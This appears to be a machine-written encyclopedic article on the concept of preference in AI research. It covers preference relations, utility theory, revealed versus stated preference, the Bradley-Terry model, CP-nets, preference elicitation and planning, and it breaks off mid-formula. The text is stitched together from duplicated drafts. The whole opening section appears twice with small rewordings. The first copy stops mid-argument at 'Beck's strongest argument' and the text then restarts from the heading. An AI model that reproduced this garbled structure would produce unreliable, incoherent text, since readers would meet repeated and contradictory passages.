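# The concept of preference in artificial intelligence research

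## What a preference is, and how one is read from choices

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which someone or something ranks one option above another. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied preferences for more than a century, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted both the concept and its mathematics from them. They now use the word for several things: a user's ranking of the options a program could offer, the quantity underlying the score that a learning algorithm maximises, a paid rater's click on the better of two answers, the output of a voting rule, and a trained model's tendency to pick one task over another. These are not obviously the same kind of thing, and the general theory of preference is a good place to start distinguishing them.

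A standard survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern what to do, unlike beliefs, which concern what is true. They are subjective because they belong to a person or group, called the bearer. They are comparative because they always involve at least two items.

Preference differs from several related concepts. A desire needs only one object, while a preference compares at least two. A person can want both tea and coffee, and her preference settles which she drinks when she can have only one. An impersonal judgement of value claims that one thing is better than another regardless of who is asking, and people often prefer the novel they consider worse. A goal is an outcome that someone works towards, but people can also have preferences about things nobody can influence,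 such as which lottery number comes up. A choice is an act, made at a particular moment from the options then available. Whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices is a long-running dispute, and much of what can be said about preferences in machines depends on it.

### The preference relation

Formal work on preference begins with a stated set of options, which in most applications must be mutually exclusive. "I prefer a dog to a cat" is ambiguous because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a household can have both. The speaker could mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she could mean that she would like a dog as well.

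Once the options are fixed, write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" in the bearer's ranking. This is weak preference, and the other two relations follow from it:

- A ≻ B (strict preference) holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- A ∼ B (indifference) holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Economists usually add two conditions. One is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who ranks every dish on a short menu meets it. Someone asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may well be unable to rank the two, and this need not mean that she is indifferent. If she were indifferent, a trivial improvement to either option would break the tie, but she would probably still be unable to rank them if one small tomb at Giza were spared. Sometimes a person can rank such options after thinking or learning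 more about them, and sometimes nothing will make her able to.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, must like tea at least as much as water. A well-known counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of transitivity can reply that the condition describes ideal reasoners rather than people with a limited sense of taste. They also point out that a trader could repeatedly take money from anyone whose strict preferences form a cycle, by charging for each swap.

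### Putting numbers on a ranking

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that one exists, because each option can be assigned the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If a person prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, the concert gets 3, the film 2 and the evening at home 1.

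(With infinitely many options the guarantee lapses. In Gérard Debreu's example of 1954, more of one good always wins, however slight the difference, and a second good only breaks ties; when both goods vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers reproduces the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the failure to finite sets, which looks like a slip, since counting always works there.)

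The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the options. Any other three descending numbers, such as 1,000, 2 and 1, would represent the same ranking equally well. They don't show whether the film is nearly as good as the concert or barely better than staying in. Economists call such a utility function ordinal.

We can measure the size of the gaps by asking the person to rank lotteries as well as outcomes, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Frank Ramsey had this idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, rests on four axioms. The ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, meaning that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. It must also satisfy independence, meaning that if one lottery is at least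 as good as another, it stays so when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. A bearer who meets all four axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If a utility function u represents the ranking in this way, the only others that do are a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, so the utilities are fixed except for scale and zero point.

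In the evening-out example, suppose the person can choose between the film for certain and a lottery that gives the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise. As p rises from zero, she reaches a point where she no longer minds which she gets, say p = 0.8. If the concert has utility 1 and home has utility 0, the film's utility must equal the expected utility of the lottery, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If the concert is instead set at 30 and home at −10, the film's utility is 22. The two scales differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On both, the step from home to film is four times the step from film to concert, a ratio we learn from the lottery and could not get from the ranking alone.

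The 0.8 reflects both how much a person likes the film and how she feels about gambling, since a cautious person will demand a high p before she gives up a sure thing. It does not mean that the film gives four fifths as much pleasure as the concert, because the zero point was arbitrary. It also can't be compared with anyone else's 0.8, because each person's scale is set separately.

### Saying and choosing

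All this takes the ranking as given, but in practice someone has to find it out. The two obvious ways are to ask the person and to observe what she chooses. A *stated preference* is what she says she would choose when nothing follows from her answer. A *revealed preference* is what she chooses when she must live with the choice or carry it out. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who talks at length about composers and concertos, but whose streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Economists tend to trust the listening record over what the man says, because saying something commits him to nothing. People who claim that they would pay more for healthy food, for example, still order the burger. But the listening record also needs interpreting, since a daughter who has his password could have played those 847 hours.

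Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent with one another. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who picks X when Y is available never pick Y and reject X from any other menu that contains both. Someone who meets this requirement across all possible menus chooses as if they had a complete and transitive ranking and always took the best option.

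### What the ranking is a ranking of

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. His colleagues doubted that anyone could measure utility, so he set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from conditions on observable purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Later work led back to utility. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable conditions on choice have the same implications for demand as ordinary utility theory, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

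Inferring preferences from choices is uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree about whether preferences *are* patterns in choice. On the behavioural reading, "Ann prefers A to B" means that she does, or would, choose A over B. On the mentalist reading, her preference is a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist reading. They argue that a science may treat preferences as real even though they are unobservable, as physics does with electrons.

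One difficulty for the behavioural reading, pressed by the economist Amartya Sen, is that a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose a dinner guest can take an apple or nothing. The apple is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, so she politely takes nothing. If the bowl also contains an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices violate the weak axiom, though there is nothing wrong with her. The natural repair is to redescribe the options, so that "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" count as different things. But to do this, an observer must use some idea of what the guest cares about, which is what her choices were supposed to reveal.

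Beliefs also make it difficult to infer preferences from choices. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make poor predictions about what Sam eats next. Daniel Hausman, a mentalist, concludes that preferences can be inferred from choices only by someone who already knows what the chooser believes. He holds that preferences are *total* subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they take into account everything the agent finds relevant, including moral commitments. They then combine with beliefs and constraints to produce a choice. People also have preferences about things that no one chooses. Hausman (2024) observes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people's votes depend on whom they want to win, even though no single voter decides who wins.

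Another objection is that defining preference as choice makes explanations of choice circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes too narrow a view of explanation. We can also explain a choice by showing how it fits into a single pattern with many others, and a preference relation does that whether or not it identifies a cause.

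Johanna Thoma has given the most developed recent defence of the behavioural reading. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that beliefs matter, because the economist must describe the options in a way that takes account of how the agent sees them. She calls this a limited mentalism and thinks it leaves the behavioural account of preference itself intact. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, because on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted steady nerves. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent. To make them consistent, the options must be something like "coffee on a morning without a meeting, when there is enough left for the flatmate", with further clauses for anything else that might sway her. But her liking for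 the taste of coffee and her wish to stay calm already explain what she did, without any attitude towards options this elaborate. She therefore argues that the ranking over these options is better understood as a summary of her choices than as something in her head. Such a summary also has the advantage of working for any consistent chooser, whatever goes on inside it, and researchers have applied the same formal apparatus to rats and pigeons.

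Beck is unpersuaded. Functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causal role, whatever it is made of, can cover rats and pigeons just as well. Beck also argues that Thoma brings the agent's motives back under another name by describing options with whatever features would alter the agent's choice. I think Beck's strongest argument is another one that uses the coffee example.

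## What a preference is, and how one is read from choices

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which someone or something ranks one option above another. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied the concept for more than a century, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it from them, along with its mathematics. They now use the word for several things: a user's ranking of the options a program could offer, the quantity behind the score that a learning algorithm maximises, a paid rater's click on the better of two answers, the output of a voting rule, and a trained model's tendency to pick one task over another. These are not obviously the same kind of thing, and the general theory of preference is a good place to start distinguishing them.

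The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a standard survey, describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern what to do, whereas beliefs concern what is true. They are subjective because each has a bearer, who may be a person or a group. They are comparative because they always involve at least two items.

Preference differs from several related concepts. A desire needs only one object, whereas a preference compares at least two. A person can want both tea and coffee, and her preference settles which she drinks when she can have only one. An impersonal judgement of value ranks things without reference to any particular person's tastes, and people quite often prefer the novel they consider worse. A goal is an outcome that someone works towards, while a preference can concern matters that nobody can influence, such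 as which lottery number comes up. A choice is an act of selecting from the options available at a particular moment. Whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of such choices is a long-running dispute, and much of what one can say about machines depends on it.

### The preference relation

Formal work begins with a stated set of options, and in most applications the options must exclude one another. "I prefer a dog to a cat" is ambiguous because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a household can have both. It could mean that the speaker would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, it could mean that she would like a dog as well.

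Given such a set, write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" in the bearer's ranking. This is weak preference, and the other two relations follow from it:

- A ≻ B (strict preference) holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- A ∼ B (indifference) holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Economists usually add two conditions. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who can rank every dish on a short menu meets this condition for those dishes. Someone asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may well be unable to rank the two, but she need not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, even a trivial improvement to either option would break the tie, yet sparing one small tomb at Giza would probably leave her as stuck as before. Further thought or information can close some of these gaps in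 a person's preferences, but not all of them.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, must like tea at least as much as water. This condition fails in a well-known case involving 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of transitivity can reply that it describes ideal reasoners rather than people with a limited sense of taste. They also point out that a trader could keep taking money from anyone whose strict preferences run in a circle by charging for each swap.

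### Putting numbers on a ranking

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, such a function always exists, because each option can be assigned the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. For a person who prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, the concert gets 3, the film 2 and the evening at home 1.

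When there are infinitely many options, it may be impossible to represent a ranking with real numbers. In a ranking of the kind Gérard Debreu discussed in 1954, the option with more of one good always ranks higher, and a second good only breaks ties. If both goods vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers reproduces this order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this claim to finite sets, which looks like a mistake, because each option in a finite set can be scored by counting the options ranked below it.

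The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the options. Any three descending numbers, such as 1,000, 2 and 1, would represent the same ranking equally well, so they don't show whether the film is nearly as good as the concert or barely better than staying in. Economists call such a utility function ordinal.

Measuring the size of the gaps requires a richer set of options. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey had the idea of asking the person to rank lotteries as well, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, rests on four axioms. The first two are that the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. The third is continuity, which means that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. The fourth is independence, which means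 that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. A bearer who meets all four axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This determines the utilities except for their scale and zero point. If u represents the ranking in this way, the only other functions that do are those of the form a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

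In the evening-out example, the person might choose between the film for certain and a lottery that gives the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise. As p rises from zero, it reaches a point at which she is indifferent between the two. If that point is p = 0.8, and the concert is set at 1 and home at 0, the film must equal the expected utility of the lottery, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Setting the concert at 30 and home at −10 would put the film at 22. The two scales differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On both, the step from home to film is four times the step from film to concert, a ratio that can be found from the lottery but not from the ranking alone.

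The 0.8 reflects both how much a person likes the film and how she feels about gambling, since a cautious person will demand a high p before she gives up a sure thing. It does not mean that the film gives four fifths of the concert's pleasure, because the zero point was arbitrary. It also cannot be compared with anyone else's 0.8, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

### Saying and choosing

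So far we have taken the ranking as given, but in practice someone has to find it out from what people say or what they choose. A *stated preference* is what a person says she would choose when nothing follows from her answer. A *revealed preference* is what she chooses when she must live with, or carry out, the choice. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines talking at length about composers and concertos while his streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Economists tend to trust the listening record more, because people often don't act on what they say. For example, people who claim they would pay more for healthy food keep ordering the burger. But choices also need interpretation, since the 847 hours could come from a daughter using his account.

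Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent with one another. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks X when Y is available, she must never pick Y and turn down X from any other menu that contains both. Someone whose choices satisfy the axiom on every possible menu chooses exactly as if she had a complete and transitive ranking and always took the best option.

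### Whether preferences are more than choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and define preference by choice. Many economists then doubted that anyone could measure utility, so he tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from conditions on observable purchases alone. Later work on this programme led back to utility. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable conditions on choice have the same implications for demand as ordinary utility theory, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices.

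Few people object to inferring preferences from choices, but philosophers disagree about whether preferences *are* patterns in choice. On the behavioural view, "Ann prefers A to B" means that she does, or would, choose A over B. On the mentalist view, her preference is a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist view by comparing preferences to electrons in physics, which are also unobservable but which a science is entitled to treat as real.

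The economist Amartya Sen pressed a difficulty for the behavioural reading, which is that a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. A dinner guest who is offered the last piece of fruit in a bowl, an apple, takes nothing out of politeness. If the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices break the weak axiom, yet they are reasonable. The natural repair is to treat "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" as different options. But this requires some idea of what the guest cares about, which the observer had hoped to learn from her choices.

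Beliefs cause a similar problem. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Daniel Hausman, a mentalist, concludes that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. He holds that preferences are *total* subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they take into account everything the agent finds relevant, including moral commitments. On his view, preferences combine with beliefs and constraints to produce a choice, and people also have preferences about things that no one chooses. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) observes that people's votes depend on whom they want to win, even though no single voter decides who wins.

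Another objection is that preferences can't explain choices if preferring something just is choosing it. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would then mean only "she chose it because she chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this assumes too narrow a view of explanation. One can also explain a choice by showing that it and many others fit a single pattern, and a preference relation describes such a pattern whether or not it identifies a cause.

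Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) is the most developed recent defence of the behavioural reading. Thoma concedes that economists must take account of the agent's beliefs by describing the options in a way that fits how the agent sees them. She calls this a limited mentalism, and thinks it is compatible with a behavioural account of preference itself.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, because on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted steady nerves. If the options are "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent. To make them consistent, the options must become something like "coffee on a morning without a meeting, when the flat is not running low", with further clauses for anything else that might sway her. But two simpler attitudes explain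 what she did: she likes the taste of coffee, and she wanted to stay calm. Thoma therefore treats the ranking over the more detailed options as a summary of her choices and doubts that it corresponds to anything in her head. Such a summary works for any consistent chooser, whatever goes on inside it, and researchers have applied the same formal apparatus to rats and pigeons.

Beck rejects this. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what material realises it, so their account can cover rats and pigeons just as well. Thoma's rule that options should be described by whatever features would alter the agent's choice also brings the agent's motives back in under another name. The coffee example raises a further objection. If an economist watches the drinker only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit the record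 perfectly. That function summarises her observed choices but is false as a claim about what produces them, as her choice on the day of the first important meeting will show.

Thoma can answer that her reading covers what the agent *would* choose as well as what the agent did choose. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction, and that anyone who makes that prediction credits the agent with a standing disposition to choose in a certain way given certain beliefs, which is a mental preference. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma restates her position more modestly. She proposes describing the options at whatever level of detail captures the choices of interest, then asking separately which mental states best explain the pattern. She expects the explanation to involve simpler and more partial attitudes than the ranking itself.

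The critics have largely won the argument about beliefs, since even Thoma's version needs beliefs to specify the options. No account holds that behaviour alone determines a preference. The remaining disagreement is about when to posit an inner cause, and some writers decline to take sides. Guala (2019) regards preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can be realised by quite different mechanisms. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) that economists need no explicit definition at all.

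Economists can perhaps leave open whether preferences are states of mind or patterns of choice, but that is harder to do when the chooser is a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists commonly hold that machines, like plants and institutions, may behave as if they had preferences without having the states of mind. On the behavioural reading, a machine that chooses consistently has preferences. Hausman now agrees with Guala that one may attribute preferences, as belief-dependent dispositions, to committees, animals and robots, but adds that the underlying causes will differ from those in people.

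### Choices that vary

Real choosers waver. Offered the same pair twice, a person may pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and the weak axiom would convict her of inconsistency when she was merely close to indifferent. A choice model deals with this by turning differences in utility into probabilities. The one that matters most in AI research is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

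P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

In the logistic model, two options with equal utilities each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The option with higher utility has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1, 88 per cent if it is 2, and 95 per cent if it is 3. Elo chess ratings commonly use the same curve in another unit, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A lead of 600 points therefore means odds of about 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, uses a normal curve instead.

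The thousand cups of coffee are no longer a problem here. If the first and last cups differ by 5 units of utility, spread evenly along the row, the drinker picks the less sweet of two neighbouring cups 50.1 per cent of the time, which no one could distinguish from a coin toss in a tasting session. Between the two end cups, she picks the less sweet one 99.3 per cent of the time.

To estimate utilities with the formula, statisticians collect many choices and find the utilities that make those choices most probable. If A beat B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is about 1. This method is convenient, but it rests on two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that each option has a single utility, so the model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time, is assigned three equal utilities, as though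 she were indifferent. The second is that the gaps measure how *reliably* one option wins, unlike the von Neumann-Morgenstern gaps in the concert lottery. A person who always takes the coffee with a free biscuit over the coffee without one shows an unlimited gap in the Bradley-Terry sense, though she might care very little about the biscuit.

### Four questions

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which a system selects its actions. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the *reward*, a number that scores the system's behaviour and often stands in for someone's preferences. A *language model* is a network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. *Post-training* is the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant, and much of it relies on comparisons between candidate answers.

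A reader who meets the word "preference" in this setting can ask whose preference it is, what it is over, what the evidence for it is, and what it will be used for. The preference might belong to a user, a paid rater, a whole population, the model, or the character that the model speaks as. What it is over depends heavily on how the options are described, as the examples of the dog and the cat and of the coffee before a meeting show. The evidence may be an answer with no consequences for the chooser, a choice that someone had to carry out, or a measurement inside the network, and each requires some assumption about what the chooser believed or registered. A ranking can be used to predict behaviour, explain it, train a system or benefit someone, and one that works well for prediction may work badly for the other purposes. Because people choose out of courtesy and principle as well as for their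 own benefit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, with Sen, that it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

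## Describing a user's preferences to a program

Programs that recommend flights, configure computers or plan deliveries have to choose among options on a person's behalf. Early AI systems did this by pursuing a goal, an explicit target that a solution either meets or misses. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak argue that goals are too crude for most such tasks because users rarely know what is available. A traveller who asks for a direct flight under £100 gets no answer if there isn't one. If she asks for any flight under £500, she may get a bad one even though a much better one was available. She would do better to give the program her ranking of flights and let it find the highest-ranked flight that exists.

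In this research, the preferences belong to the user, and the program only stores and reasons with them. *Preferences in AI* (Domshlak et al., 2011) surveys how this is done and contrasts it with work in operations research and databases. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) also covers its connections with logic. Muehlhauser's *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI* divides the work into four steps. In acquisition, the program gets information from the user by asking questions or learning from a record of earlier choices. In modelling, the designer decides what kind of relation the preferences form, for example whether it may leave two options unranked. Representation means finding a notation compact enough to store and natural enough for users to fill in. In reasoning, the program uses that notation to answer questions, such as which of today's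 flights is best.

Modelling is often the easy step, since the preference relation described in the previous section is usually enough. The difficulty is the number of options. A product with ten yes-or-no attributes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, which form 523,776 pairs. Even the most efficient sorting method could need more than 8,700 comparisons to rank all the versions, far more than any shopper would make. With thirty attributes, there are over a billion versions. Asking for a utility for each version instead of a ranking doesn't help, because there are just as many versions to evaluate.

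### Conditional preferences

Scoring each attribute separately and adding up the scores is a simple shortcut, but it works only if the attributes don't interact. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the common example of a diner who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish. No fixed pair of scores for the wines can describe this diner, because white would have to score higher than red for fish dinners and lower for meat dinners.

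A CP-net, or conditional preference network, handles such cases without numbers. For each attribute, the user names the other attributes that affect her preference over its values. These are its parents. She then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of the parents' values. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, interpret each of these rankings *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". If the parents of an attribute have the values u, and in that case the user ranks x above x′, then

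u x y ≻ u x′ y, for every assignment y of values to the remaining attributes.

This can save the user a lot of work. If none of ten yes-or-no attributes has more than two parents, the user fills in at most four lines for each attribute, or 40 in total. The saving shrinks as attributes have more parents, and an attribute with nine parents needs 512 lines.

Take a diner who prefers fish to meat, and who prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Her three statements yield four comparisons between dinners:

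- Fish with white ≻ meat with white (fish over meat, same wine).
- Fish with red ≻ meat with red (fish over meat, same wine).
- Fish with white ≻ fish with red (white wine with fish).
- Meat with red ≻ meat with white (red wine with meat).

Together these fix the whole order:

fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white.

The diner never said that fish with the wrong wine is better than meat with the right one, but this follows from preferring fish to meat when both come with red. Boutilier and colleagues point out that parents always take priority over their children in this way, although the rule does not settle whether violating one preference higher up is worse than violating several lower down.

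A diner who says "I prefer fish to meat" may be comparing only the best dinner of each kind, fish with white wine and meat with red. Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, calls this the optimistic reading and contrasts it with a strong reading, on which every fish dinner beats every meat dinner. A diner who means the optimistic reading could well rank meat with red above fish with red, but a CP-net built from her words would rank them the other way. One could try to repair the network by making the main course and the wine parents of each other, so that she prefers fish when the wine is white and meat when it is red. But the network would then no longer imply that fish with white beats meat with red, which is what she said.

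Mutual dependence can also produce contradictions. Suppose the diner still wanted white with fish and red with meat, but wanted meat whenever the wine was white and fish whenever it was red. Her preferences would then be circular, and no ranking could satisfy them all. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in an acyclic network, where no chain of dependence leads back to its starting point.

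Even an acyclic network can leave pairs of options unranked. Suppose the diner is choosing only a dish and a table. She prefers fish to meat and a table by the window to one by the door, and neither preference depends on the other. Fish by the window is best and meat by the door is worst. Fish by the door and meat by the window are each better in one respect, so her statements are compatible with either order.

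In the previous section's example of the pyramids and the panda, the person herself could not rank the two options. This diner may know that she would give up the window for the fish, but the program lacks that information. Viappiani notes that two options can be incomparable for either reason, yet the formal relation is the same in both cases.

A *generalised additive* utility function fills this gap with numbers. It scores interacting attributes as a group and then adds up the groups' scores, for example u(main course, wine) + u(table). It can therefore rank every pair of dinners, including the fish by the door and the meat by the window. However, the user has to supply scores that are comparable across groups, which is much more demanding than giving a few rankings. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) describes how compact notations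 of both kinds are also used when people vote together on combinations of attributes.

### Easy and hard questions

A program can find the best option in an acyclic CP-net by going through the attributes, parents first, and setting each one to its preferred value given its parents' values. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, and the method still works when some values are already fixed.

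Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a system for displaying medical records, in which a physician's CP-net determines the layout. By default, the system hides the CT image and shows the X-ray divided into segments. If a viewer zooms in on part of the CT image, the system keeps that choice and recomputes the rest of the layout, which brings up the ordinary X-ray and a summary of the notes. The viewer's clicks restrict the options but don't change the physician's preferences.

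Testing whether one particular option beats another is much harder. An *improving flip* changes one attribute to a value the user ranks higher, given the values of the attribute's parents. In an acyclic network, one option beats another exactly when some sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first.

The order of the flips can matter. In another example from the same paper, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. To show that he prefers a black suit with a white shirt to a white suit with a red shirt, we start from the white suit and change one item at a time. Changing the shirt first or last makes the outfit worse, because he prefers red with a matching suit. Every step is an improvement if we change the jacket to black, then the shirt to white, since the jacket and trousers now differ,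 and then the trousers to black. He therefore prefers the black suit with the white shirt.

With many attributes, the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that the problem is NP-hard even for acyclic networks, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst cases, although some special cases are tractable. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The proof draws on automated planning, where a program also searches for a sequence of steps from one state to another.

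Many applications can avoid the hard question. A shop that lists cameras for a customer needs only an order that doesn't contradict her stated preferences. For an acyclic network, a program can find such an order in time proportional to the number of attributes times the square of the number of cameras.

### Choosing the next question

Traditional elicitation methods try to measure a user's utilities precisely, often by asking about lotteries like the one between the concert and the evening at home. Viappiani objects that such questions are hard to answer and that the precision is often unnecessary. A program that has to recommend one hotel needs only enough information to pick the right one. It can therefore ask a question, update its estimate of the user's preferences, and repeat until it can make a recommendation.

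One way to choose both the recommendation and the next question is *minimax regret*. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. The maximum regret of an option x is the most utility she could lose by taking x instead of the best option:

MR(x; U) = max over options y, and over u in U, of [u(y) − u(x)].

The program recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Suppose a guest's utility for a hotel is w × comfort + (1 − w) × location, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the program does not know before she answers any questions.

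| Hotel | Comfort | Location | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Park | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Central | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The Park is the safest recommendation. Its worst case is a guest who cares only about location (w = 0), for whom the Central would be better by 4. A common strategy, described by Pigozzi and colleagues, is to ask the user to compare the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most, here the Central. If she picks the Central, w is at most 1/3, and the Central is the best hotel for every such w. If she picks the Park, w is at least 1/3, and the Park's maximum regret falls to 2, because the Grand could still be better for a guest who cares mostly about comfort. The program can stop there if a loss of 2 is acceptable, or find the best hotel by asking her to compare the Park with the Grand. Finding the best hotel therefore takes at most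 two questions, which only narrow w to a range.

The method relies on accurate answers. If a guest who loves comfort clicks on the Central by mistake, the program rules out every w above 1/3 and will never recommend the Grand. Bayesian methods avoid this by assigning a probability to each possible w and updating it after each answer, using a choice model such as Bradley-Terry to allow for mistakes. They recommend the hotel with the highest expected utility and ask the question that should raise that utility most.

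If every w is equally likely and the guest makes no mistakes, the Park starts with an expected utility of 7. Asking her to compare it with the Central raises the expected utility of the final recommendation to about 7.7, while comparing it with the Grand raises it only to 7.25. In this example, both approaches begin with the same question. Both also assume that the formula for utility is right, so the program will fit a value of w to the guest's answers even if what she really wants is a quiet room.

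Elicitation lets the program choose which questions to ask the user. Preference learning, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński define broadly as machine learning with preference data, often has to work with whatever comparisons already exist. It later became central to training language models.

### Preferences in planning

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another. Every plan must satisfy the hard constraints. Preferences are *soft constraints*, which a plan may violate at a penalty. A student who would like a coffee on the way to school might get a longer route past the coffee shop, but she will still get a route if the shop is closed.

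Version 3.0 of the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, lets users express preferences about the whole course of a plan. They can ask for a room to be clean at every moment, or for something to happen at most once. The options here are whole sequences of events, so two plans that end in the same state can still differ in rank. A formula then adds up the violations, for example

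cost = 5 × (violations of preference 1) + 7 × (violations of preference 2),

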